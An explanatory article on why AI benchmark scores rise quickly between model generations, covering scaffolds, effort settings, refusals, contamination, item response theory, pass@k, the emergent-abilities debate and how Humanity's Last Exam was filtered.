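# Elicitation and benchmark saturation: why AI test scores rise sharply from one model generation to the next

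## What a benchmark score measures and how fast scores have risen

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. Developers run new models on benchmarks before release and publish the results in their announcements, and independent testers run the same benchmarks to compare models from different companies. On many hard benchmarks, the top score by any model has risen from near zero to near the maximum within one to three years.

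Part of such a rise usually reflects an increase in AI capability. But how testers run a model, what its developer trained it on and how the test is built can also change a score, sometimes by tens of points.

### Models, tasks and graders

A language model is a program built around a large neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Its developer first trains it on a huge body of writing to predict what comes next, then trains it to follow instructions and solve problems. Most leading models of 2026 can also take in images and, with suitable software, operate a computer.

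A model generation is one release in a developer's series of models, though people use the term loosely. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was out by June 2026, Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so a one-year comparison often spans several releases. Names can also be confusing because, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse.

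Four benchmarks give a fair idea of the range. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, describes all of them:

- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,700 expert-level questions across dozens of academic subjects, some multiple-choice and some with short written answers.
- GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with several very similar options to choose from. Human experts score 81.2%.
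- SWE-bench Verified gives a model the code of a real software project and a description of a real fault, and the model has to write a working repair.
- OSWorld puts a model in front of a working computer with jobs that involve files, desktop programs and websites. Computer science students complete about 72% of them, with a median time of roughly two minutes.

A grader then decides whether each answer is correct. For a multiple-choice question, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare letters. For a software repair, it is normally a set of automated tests that the repaired program must pass. Free-form answers are harder to grade, and testers often give them to a second language model. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the published method of an independent testing company, includes all of these kinds of grader, with test suites for command-line tasks, a language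 model that checks whether two short answers are equivalent, and a language model that marks longer work against a list of criteria.

The method also sets the number of runs per model, which is three on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, and one on a 1,000-question version of HLE. With 66 tasks, solving one more raises a model's score by about 1.5 points, so small differences on Terminal-Bench deserve little weight.

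Most published percentages are pass@1 scores, which count a single attempt at each task. More generally, pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts is correct. Neither measures how reliably a model succeeds. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 deliberately easy prompts, grouped into families of four related questions. The top five models scored 96% to 98% at pass@1 but averaged 85.8% under a stricter rule that required consistent success across a family. A model with a nearly perfect benchmark score can therefore still fail a slightly reworded version of a question it has answered correctly.

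### One model, several scores

A benchmark score describes a model with particular settings, inside a particular scaffold, on one version of a test, though people speak of "GPT-6's score" as if it depended on the model alone. The scaffold, which many testers call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The settings include "effort", which controls how much computation the model uses before it answers.

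Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out, clearly show how much a score can depend on the scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared two scaffolds on the same model and games. The best result was 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The model reached 99.9% with the other scaffold, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long sessions.

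Press coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which had printed the comparison itself, pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the 7.8% came from the standard scaffold, so the two scores weren't comparable. On the standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase but smaller than the one people repeated.

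Refusals can matter just as much. Claude Fable 5 declines many questions that touch on biology or computer security, and testers can either count a refusal as a wrong answer or pass the question to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when the testing company Vals AI had an older Claude model answer the refused questions. The score fell below 60% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, even though the model's knowledge of science had not changed.

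Some testers now report scores both with and without credit for tasks that needed help from fallback models. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with that credit and 79.03% when those tasks count as failed. It also states that the model ran at the maximum effort setting. In the launch table of OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, each score is the best the model achieved at any effort level. This is a reasonable way to show what a model can do, but a poor guide to the results a user will get on default settings.

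The version of a test is easy to overlook when comparing scores. The top score on OSWorld at the end of 2025 was 72.6%, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported the same score for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. The match is a coincidence, because OSWorld 2.0 is a different test, and OpenAI used a subset of it that works offline and awards partial credit. Plotting the two scores on one line would make it look as if there had been no progress in nine months.

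Three terms help explain benchmark scores. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, computing time or further training to get a model to show what it can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled without retraining when the company retained the model's reasoning between steps and turned on the condensing of long sessions. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, so that the model may remember an answer it could not have worked out. Saturation occurs when the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

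### The size of the rises

Most of the 2024 and 2025 scores below come from Stanford HAI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recorded scores at the start and end of 2025 to grade a forecasting survey. R&D World (2026), a trade publication, collected the June 2026 results from the developers' own documents. The remaining figures come from OpenAI's launch table.

| Benchmark | Starting top score | Top score in 2025 | Latest figure in 2026 |
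|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | under 10% (2024; Stanford HAI) | 38.3% (Stanford HAI) | 65.0% with tools (September; OpenAI) |
| OSWorld | about 12% (2024; Stanford HAI); 24.5% (start of 2025; Epoch AI) | 66.3%, later corrected to 72.6% (Epoch AI) | 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified (June; R&D World) |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.7% (late 2024; Stanford HAI) | 93% (Stanford HAI) | 96.0% (September; OpenAI) |
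| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0%, then 71.7% (start of 2025; Epoch AI) | 80.9% (Epoch AI) | 95.5% (June; R&D World) |

HLE's makers designed it to be hard for AI, but the top score still rose by about 30 percentage points in one year. Later gains are harder to measure because the 2026 figure allows tools such as web search. In June 2026, the best result was 59.0% without tools and 64.7% with them. September's 65.0% was only slightly higher.

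The size of OSWorld's "one-year rise" depends on the starting score. Stanford HAI starts from about 12%, a score from the benchmark's early days. Epoch AI starts from 24.5%, the top score at the start of 2025. The 48-point gain from there to the corrected 72.6% is the better estimate of the year's rise. The 2026 figure comes from a revised version of the test, so the last step in that row is only roughly comparable with the others.

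SWE-bench Verified has two starting scores because the organizers of the forecasting survey updated its reference figures several weeks after sending it out. The survey originally listed 55.0% as the top score, but by the time of the update OpenAI's o3 model had raised it to 71.7%. The gain over 2025 was 26 points from the original figure and nine points from the updated one.

By September 2026, scores on GPQA Diamond had little room to rise. The six models in OpenAI's table from that month all score between 92.6% and 96.0%, and their order within that range no longer means much. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash beats Claude Fable 5.1 on the test by 95.3% to 93.7%, although Fable 5.1 leads it by seven points on Artificial Analysis' combined index of many tests. Refusals may explain part of that reversal. Artificial Analysis now lists both GPQA Diamond and the full HLE as legacy tests, and has replaced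 the full HLE with the 1,000-question HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on HLE-Diamond in November 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second. OpenAI's September table omits SWE-bench Verified.

Scores have also risen sharply on benchmarks other than these four. Stanford HAI reports that scores on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level computer security challenges, rose from 15% in 2024 to 93%, and that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 20% to 77.3% in about a year. On other tests, scores have barely changed. On TaxEval v2, a set of more than 1,500 tax questions, the 15 best models in early 2026 scored within three points of one another, and one of them was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Fast-rising benchmarks get the headlines, so people who rely on headlines will overestimate how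 typical those benchmarks are.

### Percentages of a human baseline

The table omits a widely available figure for SWE-bench Verified. The *AI Index Report* puts performance at approximately 60% in 2024 and "close to 100%" in 2025. The 2025 figure is wrong if read as the share of tasks solved, because the best system still failed roughly a fifth of them at the end of that year.

The explanation is in the preceding paragraph of the report and in a footnote to its chart. To put very different tests on one graph, Stanford HAI divides each year's best score by the human baseline for that test:

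scaled score = (best model's score ÷ human baseline) × 100%

A value of 105% means the model scored 5% higher than the human baseline. OSWorld's 66.3% becomes about 92% on this scale, because the human baseline is 72.35%. GPQA Diamond's 93% becomes about 115%. For SWE-bench Verified, a raw score of 80.9% converts to about 100% only if the human baseline is also near 80%.

The same chapter later gives a raw score of about 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified for the leading model as of February 2026, in a comparison that ran every model in the same scaffold. Two other figures from within a few months of it can also be right, because they measure different things: 80.9% is the best result from any set-up, and "close to 100%" is relative to people. Raw scores came near 100% only in 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 reached 95.5%.

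### Possible causes of a rise

Few of the 2025 rises surprised close observers. The survey that Epoch AI analyzed collected forecasts from 421 people, most of whom had some background in AI. Their median forecast was 60% for OSWorld and 62% for Cybench, while the eventual scores were 72.6% and 82%. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, 88%, was too high.

The forecasters gave three kinds of reasons for expecting a high score on SWE-bench Verified, and only the first is straightforwardly about better models. Some thought that coding tasks suit models trained to reason at length. Others observed that companies work on this particular benchmark, and that some employees have the job of raising the score. Others relied on the usual pattern in which scores climb quickly once they leave the bottom of the scale.

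When a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, a small, steady gain in ability can cause a sudden jump in score, because many tasks come within reach at the same time. Better elicitation can raise the score of a model that has not changed, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, may raise scores by adding new abilities or mostly by making the model more consistent at tasks it could already do occasionally. Researchers disagree about the balance.

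Developers may also train on material that resembles a benchmark's tasks without containing its questions, which can raise the score more than it improves performance on anything else. In contamination, the training data contains the answers themselves. Faulty questions and graders usually lower scores and keep even a perfect solver below 100%, but fixing the test can suddenly raise every score. And the new model may simply be more capable. If so, it should score higher on many unrelated benchmarks at once, including on questions written after its training ended, and do better at real work.

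## Why steady gains in ability can produce sudden jumps in score

A model family whose ability grows by the same amount every six months will not gain the same number of points each time. Item response theory, a statistical method from the study of human exams, shows why with a short formula.

### The logistic curve

Item response theory places the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies a common version of it, the two-parameter logistic model, to language models:

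chance of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

- θ (theta) is the model's ability.
- b is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of answering correctly.
- a is the question's slope, which sets how sharply the chance rises as ability passes the difficulty.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

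Suppose that every question on a benchmark has a slope of 1 and the same difficulty, and that a model starts 3 units below that difficulty. Its expected score is 4.7%. A gain of 2 units raises the score to 26.9%, a second equal gain raises it to 73.1%, and a third raises it to 95.3%. The three gains add 22, 46 and 22 points, and a fourth would add only 4. Someone watching the scores would see slow progress, then a breakthrough, then a plateau, although the model improved at a constant rate.

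Nobody can measure ability independently of test results, so the meaning of "steady progress" depends on the scale. On this scale, a gain of 2 units multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 7.4 wherever the model starts, so steady progress means that the odds grow by a constant factor. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, is based on a similar curve.

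The curve also makes gains near the top of the scale look smaller. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 9 points during 2025, from 71.7% to 80.9%, and by almost 15 more by June 2026, to 95.5%. If the tasks were all equally hard, the second rise would reflect about three times as much added ability as the first, despite being only 1.6 times as large in points.

Real questions differ in difficulty, and a benchmark's score is the average over all of them. The table compares the equally hard questions above with a set whose difficulties are spread evenly from 6 units below average to 6 units above. The last column is for equally hard questions with four answer options each.

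| Ability minus average difficulty | Questions equally hard | Difficulty widely spread | Equally hard, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 25.4% | 28.6% |
| −1 | 26.9% | 41.7% | 45.2% |
| +1 | 73.1% | 58.3% | 79.8% |
| +3 | 95.3% | 74.6% | 96.4% |

When the questions vary widely in difficulty, each gain of 2 units in ability adds 16 or 17 points, without a sudden jump. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 10.3 units of ability on this set, compared with 4.4 when all the questions are equally hard. A benchmark made entirely of expert-level questions may therefore stay near zero for longer than a mixed one and then rise much faster.

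The last column uses a third parameter, c, which *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes as a guessing floor. The formula becomes c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b)). When each question has four answer options, c is about 25%, so a score of 28.6% is hardly better than guessing.

Slopes also vary between questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct answer, and found that slopes varied roughly tenfold within each. The chance of success on a question rises from 10% to 90% over about 1.5 units of ability if its slope is 3, but over almost 15 units if its slope is 0.3. A real benchmark's curve combines many such questions, so it will not follow the textbook shape exactly.

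### Tasks that need every step right

Many newer benchmarks set long tasks, and a single mistake can ruin the result. If a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and mistakes are independent and permanent, then the chance of finishing correctly is p multiplied by itself n times:

chance of success = pⁿ

A model that is 90% reliable on each step of a 20-step task has a 12% chance of completing the whole task. At 95% reliability per step, the chance is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise the score only from 90% to 99%.

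The two effects compound. If each of the 20 steps follows the logistic curve with a slope of 1, a model whose ability is 1 unit above each step's difficulty gets a step right 73.1% of the time but finishes only 0.2% of the tasks. A gain of 2 units raises the task score to 38%, and another 2 units raise it to 87%. Before the first gain, the model seems unable to do the tasks, even though it already gets most individual steps right.

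*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges the formula to find the task length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s. That length is ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps, where p is the model's reliability per step. For a success rate of 50%, a model with 90% reliability per step can manage tasks of about 7 steps. At 99% it can manage 69, and at 99.9% about 690. Late improvements that look negligible on a test of short questions can therefore multiply the length of the tasks a model can complete.

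Real models can do better or worse than this arithmetic implies. The same work found that reliability per step changes over a long task, and that models sometimes correct their own mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) reports that accuracy falls quickly on long puzzles and algorithmic tasks even when every step is simple, and that the failures often come from carrying out a sound plan badly.

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) compared procedures of 5 and 95 steps. On the longer procedures, the share of answers in which the model visibly carried out the right number of steps was 57 percentage points lower for one model but only 2.7 points lower for another. Nearly all of the decline came from models doing too few steps, whereas the formula assumes occasional random slips. So pⁿ explains why scores on long tasks can rise abruptly, but it predicts a particular model's score poorly.

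### Whether the scoring rule creates the jump

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether sudden jumps reflect changes in the models or in how people score them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

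*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes much of the suddenness to all-or-nothing scoring. Language models produce text one fragment, or token, at a time. In the paper's account, the probability of getting each token right rises smoothly as models in a family grow. But if an answer has L tokens and all of them must be correct, the score is roughly that probability to the power L, which stays near zero at first and then rises steeply. Small tests exaggerate the effect, since a test with 100 questions cannot distinguish a success rate of 0.2% from zero.

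"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested in three ways whether sudden jumps come from how answers are scored. The first test gave arithmetic problems to four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). On the longer answers, exact-answer accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but rescoring the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens showed smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored better than chance.

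Next, they examined published claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of those claims. One gives credit only for an exact match with the expected text, and the other only when the correct option is the model's most probable choice. Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Networks that improved smoothly at recognizing single handwritten characters seemed to acquire an ability suddenly when the test required several correct answers in a row.

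The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a scoring rule used by most tasks would be present in most of the jumps even if it didn't cause them. The rescoring of fixed outputs is much more convincing, because it shows that a jump can appear or vanish with no change in the model. However, Schaeffer and his coauthors wrote that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

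In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepts the arithmetic but disputes its importance, because someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and partial credit for 37 is of little use to them. Wei also gives counterexamples, such as a task of converting text into phonetic symbols, where even a smooth measure of the probability of the right answer bends sharply at a certain model size. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the mirage argument does not explain when a score will jump or on which metrics, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense.

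Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the metric explanation in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch and compared their scores with their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in its training text. On MMLU, a four-option exam covering many subjects, accuracy stayed near 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Scores on three other exam and mathematics benchmarks began to rise at about the same loss.

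Du and colleagues still found a turning point on MMLU when they switched to a continuous measure, the probability of the correct answer. The turning point also remained, in effect, under the Brier score, a measure of squared error that had made jumps disappear in the 2023 study. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but only to the level that a model would reach by giving all four options equal probability. Scores rose gradually after the threshold, so the curve has a bend rather than a jump.

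A later paper by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, complicates Schaeffer's earlier account. It followed individual multiple-choice questions through each stage of scoring. On one science benchmark, the raw log-probability of the correct answer tracked training computation closely for about 90% of the questions. Once the score took the wrong options into account, it did so for only about 40%. A model's choice also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options, and changes in those are harder to forecast. Switching to the Brier score did not restore predictability.

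Two further studies found jumps in the models themselves. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. On long additions, the runs fell into two clusters, one that succeeded and one that failed. The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size, but training only one model per size could show a sudden breakthrough. The clusters remained under a continuous measure of error. In a similar experiment with MMLU, 80 partly reset copies of one small model split into those that could produce a valid multiple-choice answer and those that could not.

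Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked at single tokens, where small improvements can't compound over a long answer. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. The timing of the jump varied with the model's random starting point. The jump coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text. Copying 16 of the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump recovered most of the gain, which is good evidence that the patterns caused it.

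The scoring rule can create a jump, but not all jumps come from it. The studies that found real jumps mostly used small models and narrow skills, and *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found that training on a task makes the jump appear in weaker models. A benchmark with hundreds of varied questions averages over many skills learned at different times, which should smooth out most single breakthroughs. All-or-nothing scoring, by contrast, affects every question at once. On SWE-bench Verified, a repair that fails one required test earns no credit, so a steady fall in the number of mistakes can produce a steep rise in the score. The rise still matters to a programmer, who needs the whole repair to work.

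### Where a new benchmark starts on the curve

The makers of a hard benchmark can make scores start low by removing questions that existing models answer correctly. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, did this with HLE, which they built with nearly 1,000 expert contributors (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). A $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

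Before submitting a question, a contributor had to test it on several leading models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no images. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions, which then went through two rounds of expert review. The public set now has 2,500 questions, fewer than the 2,700 in Stanford HAI's description, probably because the organizers removed faulty and easily searchable questions after release.

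The first scores were very low. GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say the low scores were "partially by design". They also warn that small changes near zero mean little, because models answer inconsistently. o1 had already failed every short-answer question in the set once, so much of its 8.0% came from questions it got right on a second try.

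How much of the later rise the filter produced depends partly on whether it put the models used for filtering at a particular disadvantage. If they failed mostly because of bad luck or weaknesses specific to them, other models of similar ability should have scored much higher. Grok 2, which was not used for filtering, scored 3.0%, in the same range as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the questions without images, DeepSeek-R1, which was also not used, scored 8.5%, against 7.8% for o1. The largest gap was for o3-mini, another model not used for filtering, which scored 13.4%. Even if o3-mini was no more capable than o1, this disadvantage would explain less than 6 points of the rise in the top score from 8.0% to 38.3% by the end of 2025.

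Filtering also removes questions that are easy for every model, and this has a larger effect. The submission log is only a rough guide to the size of that effect. About four in five attempts did not yield a question for review, but contributors could try several versions of one question, and one correct answer from any model was usually enough to reject it. The logistic model gives a cleaner estimate. The table below shows the expected scores of six models of average ability, and of two later, more capable models, on the widely spread questions from the earlier table when only the questions that all six fail are kept.

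| Ability gained since filtering | Score on all questions | Score on filtered questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 4.4% |
| 2 units | 66.5% | 19.4% |
| 4 units | 82.3% | 50.7% |

The same improvement in ability raises the score by 32 points on the full set and by 46 on the filtered one. In this example, filtering accounts for 14 of the 46 points, or a little under a third. The extra points all come in the second half. Over the first 2 units, the filtered score rises by 15 points, slightly less than the unfiltered one. Filtering changes the starting level far more than the early pace, which makes the rise look more dramatic. The filtered score grows more than elevenfold, from 4% to 51%, while the unfiltered score less than doubles, from 50% to 82%.

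The figures depend on the assumed spread of difficulty, and HLE's real spread before filtering is unknown. But in any version of the calculation, models that do not improve stay near the bottom. Phan and colleagues expected rapid improvement and wrote in their paper that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. The top score that year was about 12 points below that.

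## How prompts, tools and computing time change the score of the same model

The calculations above assume that ability grows while the testing method stays the same. Testers can also raise a finished model's score through better elicitation. This adds to the rise between generations only if the newer model was tested with better elicitation than the older one. This happens easily, because developers want to show their newest model at its best and have little reason to retest last year's.

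### Worked examples and written reasoning

The simplest change is to put a few solved examples in the prompt before the question, a method called few-shot prompting. The examples don't change the model's parameters. They show the expected format and kind of answer, which prevents mistakes unrelated to the question's difficulty. The model has to process the extra text every time, and the examples help less when it would have understood the task without them.

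Worked examples can also lower a model's score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 tasks from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test. The scaffold with worked examples was joint best for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but second worst for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the gap between the two models grew from one task to three. This evidence is weak, because in another scaffold Sonnet's score moved by two tasks, from 73.3% to 86.7%, when the testers reran it without changing anything. The paper also cites a finding that the example file for τ-bench's airline tasks overlaps with the benchmark's test set, so examples can leak answers.

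Another method is to have the model write out its reasoning before it answers. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so an immediate answer to a hard problem gets very little computation. Writing intermediate steps adds more, and later steps can build on earlier results. But written reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, and an early mistake may carry through to the answer.

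Developers now use reinforcement learning to train most leading models to reason step by step without being told to, so adding that instruction to a prompt helps little. Testers instead choose how long the model may reason.

### Several attempts at one question

If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

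If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten independent attempts all fail about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so its pass@10, the chance that at least one succeeds, is about 89%. But most benchmarks accept only one answer. A model that produces ten answers and submits one at random still scores 20%, so the extra attempts help only if something can pick out a correct answer.

Majority voting submits the most common answer from several attempts. It works when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A vote over 5 attempts is right 68% of the time, and a vote over 25 is right 85% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the same votes lower its chances to 32% and 15%. After a few dozen attempts, more votes change the winning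 answer on few questions. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters.

Best-of-k selection instead uses a checker, such as a set of software tests or a second model trained to grade solutions. With a perfect checker, the score equals pass@k. An imperfect checker might pass every correct answer but also one in ten wrong answers, and the system might then submit one of the passing answers at random. In the earlier example, each attempt would have a 20% chance of being correct and an 8% chance of being wrong but passing. Ten attempts would give a score of 69% instead of 89%. No number of attempts could raise it above 71%, because only 20 in every 28 passing answers are correct.

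The formula also describes a single question, whereas a benchmark mixes questions a model usually gets right with others it never will. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) shows how much this mix matters. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of several hundred original mathematics problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on each of 290 problems. The last column below gives the formula's prediction if every problem had the same 29% chance of being solved on each run.

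| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | Prediction with equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 75% |
| 8 | 43% | 94% |
| 16 | 45% | 99.6% |
| 32 | 46% | over 99.9% |

Each doubling of the number of attempts added less than the one before. Epoch AI also picked ten problems that no model had solved in any run and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none of them. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50% no matter how many attempts it had. GPT-5 may still have had a tiny chance of solving a few of the problems, which no practical number of runs could rule out.

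FrontierMath suits this kind of analysis because its answers are hard to guess. On a four-option test, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time, so pass@10 barely measures ability.

### Longer reasoning

In December 2024, OpenAI showed how much a large computing budget could raise a score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports tests of o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model, on 100 private grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the ARC-AGI series. The model scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle. With 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%, a gain of about 1.6 points for each doubling of computation. At the prices ARC Prize later applied, the cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560, while a person would have charged about $5.

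GPT-4o had scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1, but computing time isn't the only reason o3-preview did so much better. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and it was a different kind of model from GPT-4o. Even the lower-compute run used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so neither run shows how well o3-preview would do if it answered quickly.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was yet another model, with less computing time available. It scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were correct. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%, well below the medium-effort score. The 82% figure overstates the model's ability, because it tended to finish the easier puzzles first. ARC Prize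 kept both figures off its leaderboard.

A higher token limit can raise a model's score simply by cutting it off less often. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath when Epoch AI allowed 100,000 tokens per problem, and 29% when it allowed 1 million. GPT-5 had exceeded the smaller limit on only 3% of the problems, so being cut off can explain at most 3 of the 4 points. The rest could be chance, or GPT-5 may have planned differently because the prompt stated a larger limit.

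How much GPT-6 Astra gained from extra reasoning on ARC-AGI-3 also depended on the scaffold. On the standard scaffold, ARC Prize measured 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at maximum. With reasoning turned off, the model scored 35.2%, twice its low-effort result. On the scaffold that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. The maximum setting also cost less than medium on the standard scaffold, about $26,000 against $48,000, probably because a model that works out the rules early needs fewer turns.

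More reasoning isn't always better, even when the model finishes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, and higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. A tester who wants a model's best score therefore has to try several settings, and picking the best of several noisy results raises the reported score slightly by chance.

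### Tools and scaffolds

Tools handle tasks that a model does unreliably on its own. A Python interpreter does long calculations, and a search engine looks up obscure facts. In Epoch AI's comparison, ChatGPT Agent was the only system with web search, and it solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other model had solved. But it scored 27% in a single run, slightly below GPT-5's 29%. Search probably helped it solve different problems without making it better overall.

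Scaffolds matter most on long tasks, where a model has to remember what it has already tried. The standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. OpenAI turned on two settings that fixed both problems, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

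More elaborate scaffolds let a model revise its own memory, skills and tools as it works. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tested this on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could not revise its memory, 59.3 when it could, and 77.5 when it could also revise its skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 under the same three conditions. Anyone can study public games in advance, so gains on private ones might be smaller.

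Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared scaffolds under tighter control. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that require browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds: a simple loop that alternates reasoning with action, a system with separate planner, actor and rater roles, and one that writes a complete plan before acting. On the harder of the two levels tested, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points when Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault, and by 14 points when those attempts counted as failures. GPT-5.5's score changed by only 6 points.

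Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but the most capable Claude model gained the most from structure on the harder tasks. Elicitation may therefore not become less important as models improve. A significant flaw in the comparison is that the simple loop had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so some of the 28 points may come from the tool.

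Score differences on public leaderboards are larger, but the comparisons are less controlled. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Have Converged* that nine scaffolds running Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a range of 29.8 points. The top thirty entries on the whole leaderboard were only 8.8 points apart. Different teams submitted these results at different times, so effort and tuning varied along with scaffold design. Three submissions using the same company's scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

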